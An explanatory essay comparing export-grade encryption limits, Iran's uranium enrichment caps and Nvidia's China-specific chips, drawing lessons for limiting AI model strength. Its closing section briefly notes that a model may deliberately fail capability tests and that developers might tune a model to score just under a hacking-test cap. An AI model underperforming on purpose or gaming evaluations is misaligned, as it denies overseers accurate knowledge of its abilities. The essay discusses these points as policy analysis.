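Governments have already tried limiting the strength of other technologies, as a ministry would if it deliberately kept its AI clerk weak. In the 1990s the United States generally let companies export encryption only if the keys were short enough for its own agencies to break. In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium only to the level needed for power stations. Since 2022 Nvidia has designed AI chips for China that fall just below American export limits.

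### Export-grade encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of *k* bits, each 0 or 1, has 2ᵏ possible values. An eavesdropper can try them all, and every extra bit doubles the work. The last column below shows how long trying every key would take on a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built in 1998.

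| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁰ years |

Americans could use encryption of any strength within the United States. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry that companies could easily export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. Stronger products usually needed a licence, though banks could get them for financial transactions. A workable key length had to be long enough to keep out criminals but short enough for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to break. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) found no specific analysis to support the 40-bit figure and considered it most likely a political compromise.

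Amateurs were soon breaking these keys, and then longer ones.

| Date | Key length | Time taken | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | 8 days | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | 8 days | One $83,000 graphics computer |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | 3.5 hours | About 250 workstations |
| 1997 | 56 bits | 96 days | Volunteers' computers |
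| February 1998 | 56 bits | 41 days | Volunteers' computers |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | 56 hours | EFF's machine, which cost less than $250,000 |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | 22 hours 15 minutes | EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs |

The 56-bit keys belonged to the Data Encryption Standard, which the American government adopted in 1977. EFF (1999) gives the times for the first three of those breaks, although EFF's *Cracking DES* puts the February 1998 search at 39 days. The 56-hour result involved some luck. At EFF's reported speed of 88 billion keys a second, the machine found the right key after trying only a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would have taken nearly five days.

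Cheaper computing helped the NSA as well as criminals, so it did not have to close the window between the key lengths each could break. If the agency could test a million times as many keys as a criminal in the same time, it could break keys about 20 bits longer, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Both edges of the window would rise as computers improved, and a limit that rose with them could stay inside. But the limit for general exports stayed at 40 bits until December 1996. The NSA also wanted to read a great many messages, while a criminal might need only one credit card number. If the agency had to break a million keys for every one the criminal broke, its advantage would disappear.

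The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how the government retreated in stages. In December 1996 it allowed 56-bit exports from companies that promised to add "key recovery", a system in which a third party holds a spare key that the police can obtain. The government dropped that condition for 56-bit products in September 1998, two months after EFF's machine broke a 56-bit key.

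By then businesses were pressing hard for looser rules. Most companies did not want to make one product for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else, so the export rule also held back encryption inside the United States. Foreign competitors were not bound by the rule, and a 1999 study found more than 800 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them strong. Printed books could be exported legally, so one American company got around the rule by having a Swiss firm write a program from specifications in a book. The Economic Strategy Institute forecast that the policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002, though that figure relies on guesses about lost sales. In 1999, 257 members of the House of Representatives, well over half, sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

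In January 2000 the US government relented and, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), allowed exports of encryption with any key length to private users in all but a few sanctioned countries. It also promised American companies new opportunities in the global market.

The export controls partly achieved their aim, which was to delay strong encryption, since officials knew they could not stop it forever. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed its spread because American software dominated the market and few foreign firms built encryption into general products. It also noted that the major powers used their own encryption, which American export rules could not affect, and that few Americans used encryption even though no rule stopped them. The controls therefore worked best on ordinary users, who interested the intelligence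 agencies least.

Many web servers also still supported the weak keys 15 years after the rule ended, long after anyone needed them. The 1992 deal had limited the keys that programs use to agree on a shared secret to 512 bits. (These keys rest on different mathematics, so their lengths are not comparable with the ones above.) In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack in which someone between a browser and a server exploits a fault in the browser to make it accept a 512-bit key. By then, according to Feisty Duck, breaking such a key took hours and could cost as little as $100.

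Censys' *The FREAK Attack* reports that 36.7% of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable when FREAK became public. LWN noted that the NSA's website was among those affected. FREAK was hard to use because the attacker also needed a server that kept the same weak key for some time, as Threatpost (2016) explains. Two months later, researchers found Logjam, a similar flaw that also came from the old export rules.

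### Uranium enrichment

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on. Most nuclear power stations need fuel that is 3% to 5% uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90%. To enrich uranium, a plant turns it into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, which gradually separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. This produces a small amount of enriched uranium and a large amount of depleted waste, known as tails.

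Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If *F* kilograms of feed with a share *x*₁ of uranium-235 become *P* kilograms of product with a share *x*₂ and *W* kilograms of waste with a share *x*₃, the work is

*P* × V(*x*₂) + *W* × V(*x*₃) − *F* × V(*x*₁)

where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The function V is high for material that is nearly pure in either kind of uranium and zero for an equal mixture, so the formula measures how much purer the plant has made its material overall.

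Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% goes into reaching 4%. With 0.3% tails, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes 218 kg of natural uranium and 193 separative work units. If the second stage starts at 4% and its waste has the same 0.711% concentration as natural uranium, so it can go back in at the start, that stage needs 27.1 kg of 4% material. Each of those kilograms took 5.28 units to make, for a total of 143 units, or 74% of the work. If the second stage also strips its waste down to 0.3%, the first stage's share is 66%.

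Counting atoms shows why the first stage is so large. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about 7 of uranium-235. To get to 4%, the plant has to remove about 825 of the others. To get from there to 90%, it has to remove only about 167 more. (This ignores the uranium-235 lost in the waste.)

| Enrichment | Typical use | Share of the work for 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Iran's limit under the 2015 agreement | 73% |
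| 4% | Power stations | 74% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 92% |
| 60% | Iran's stock before the 2025 war | 98% |

A limit on enrichment alone would therefore have left Iran close to a bomb. The 2015 agreement between Iran, the United States and five other powers also limited Iran to 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, and 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, counts about 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb. Producing that much in uranium enriched to 90% takes about 840 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%, about four times what Iran could keep.

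These other limits greatly lengthened the time Iran would have needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. The centrifuges could each do roughly 0.9 units of work a year, or about 4,550 in total. Starting with the permitted stock, Iran would still have needed about 4,400 units for one bomb, which would have taken almost a year. With an unlimited stock of 3.67% uranium, it would have taken less than four months. A year was long enough for inspectors to notice and for other governments to respond.

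The arrangement worked for about three and a half years. Inspectors visited the plants, sealed equipment and measured enrichment continuously, and reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. In 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and reached 60% enrichment in 2021.

Inspectors could measure each step of Iran's uranium enrichment but had no power to prevent it. B1TV's *Raport secret* reports that Iran had 182.3 kg of 60% uranium in October 2024, and that 42 kg would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg, enough for ten. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspections were almost daily until then. Inspectors have not been able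 to verify the 60% uranium, or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, since the bombing.

A second war began in February 2026. In WSOC-TV's *Iran's highly enriched uranium likely is at the Isfahan site* (2026), the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that most of the uranium enriched to 60% was probably still at the Isfahan complex. His evidence included a June 2025 satellite image of a truck taking 18 containers into a tunnel. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Grossi said in November that Iran would not let the inspectors return without a wider political agreement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026).

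A country can also have nuclear power without enriching uranium. Iran's Bushehr power station runs on imported Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*, and inspectors have visited it during the present dispute. Anthropic's code-scanning product similarly gives customers a list of faults without giving them control of the model that found them. The customer then depends on the supplier, which is one reason Iran gave for wanting its own enrichment plants.

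### AI chips for China

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that were very fast at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic at the same speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similarly limited version of the newer H100.

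Slower links between chips matter mostly in training, when thousands of chips have to work on one model, but good engineers can partly make up for them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software it wrote to compensate for the slow links. V3 was the basis for R1, whose release sent Nvidia's shares down in January 2025.

The government closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of link speed. The new rule used "total processing performance", a chip's arithmetic speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with, and the amount of that performance per unit of chip area. One threshold for total processing performance was 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370, against about 15,800 for the H100. But its memory was larger and faster than the H100's, which is useful for running trained models.

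| Date | American rule | Effect on Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on arithmetic and link speed together | No A100 or H100; Nvidia offers the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Limits on arithmetic speed and density | No A800 or H800; Nvidia offers the H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | H20 sales stop |
| August 2025 | Some licences granted | H20 sales can resume |
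| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Some H200 sales |
| November 2026 | Licence needed for large-scale remote access | Limits on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |

The H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as the H100, so the January 2026 rule let China buy chips nearly seven times as fast as the H20. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* suggests that officials hoped sales would slow China's effort to make its own chips, while the newest American designs stayed out of reach. This argument is serious because a strict limit gives the buyer a reason to develop a supply the limit doesn't cover. Nvidia had also lobbied for months. No new evidence had shown that such chips were safer than they had seemed. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included a 25% tariff and a cap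 on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers.

China then restricted the imports to encourage its companies to buy domestic chips. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, and Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them. Nvidia gave no reason, but a researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) said that China had already refused most deliveries.

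Chinese companies could also rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. A new American rule of 16 November therefore covers data centres anywhere in the world. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to a combined performance of more than 12 million. Data centres that share work count as one. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

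Counting combined performance fixes a weakness of the earlier limits, which applied to each chip, so a customer could make up for slow chips by buying more. But the new threshold is still generous, at about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of full speed, these could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow for training any model, in about 39 days.

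The timing of the rule was also political. The Treasury secretary had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the department might have held back to avoid straining relations with Beijing, as ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports.

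### What carries over to AI models

Governments could measure the strength of all three technologies. Anyone can calculate the number of possible 40-bit keys, a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, and engineers can work out a chip's arithmetic speed from its design. There is no comparable measure of what an AI model can do. An inspector can add up the computation used to train a model, but has to infer its abilities from tests. The model may fail a test despite having the ability, because it had poor tools or because it did badly on purpose.

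It is much harder to tell how close a permitted AI model is to a forbidden one than to tell how close uranium is to weapons grade. If a country has uranium enriched to 4%, an observer who knows this can calculate that about a quarter of the enrichment work remains. A model that finds and repairs software faults may also be most of the way to attacking software, but nobody has a formula for how much work is left.

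Inspectors can also weigh uranium and seal it in a container, and it doesn't multiply. In June 2025, Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for about ten bombs. The IAEA can no longer verify that stock, but it hasn't grown unless Iran has enriched more since. A thief who steals a model's parameters can make any number of copies, and a seal on the original hard drive would not reveal them.

A limit on training computation is more like the 40-bit limit on encryption keys than the limit on uranium enrichment. The 40-bit limit lost its value as the same number of keys became easier to search. A fixed cap on training computation similarly allows stronger models every year, because the computation needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling. In contrast, a kilogram of 90% uranium with 0.3% tails will always take 193 units of separative work, although better centrifuges can do that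 work more cheaply.

AI companies would probably also design their systems to fall just within any limit, as Nvidia did with its chips, and improve whatever the limit didn't cover. Nvidia kept the A800's arithmetic speed when the rule allowed it to slow the links between chips instead, and gave the H20 better memory when the rule counted arithmetic. If the law capped training, a company could spend more computation on running its models. If the law set a maximum score on a hacking test, a company might train its model to score just below the maximum while improving it at kinds of attack the test didn't include.

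The history of encryption also suggests that the minimum strength a system needs to be useful can rise. A 40-bit key stopped protecting customers once amateurs could break it. An AI clerk that can spot most forged payslips today may miss most of them in three years, when criminals have better models to forge them with. The ministry would then need a stronger clerk to do the same job. It would also have to find and switch off every copy of the old one, because a forgotten copy that could still approve claims would be the easiest to deceive.
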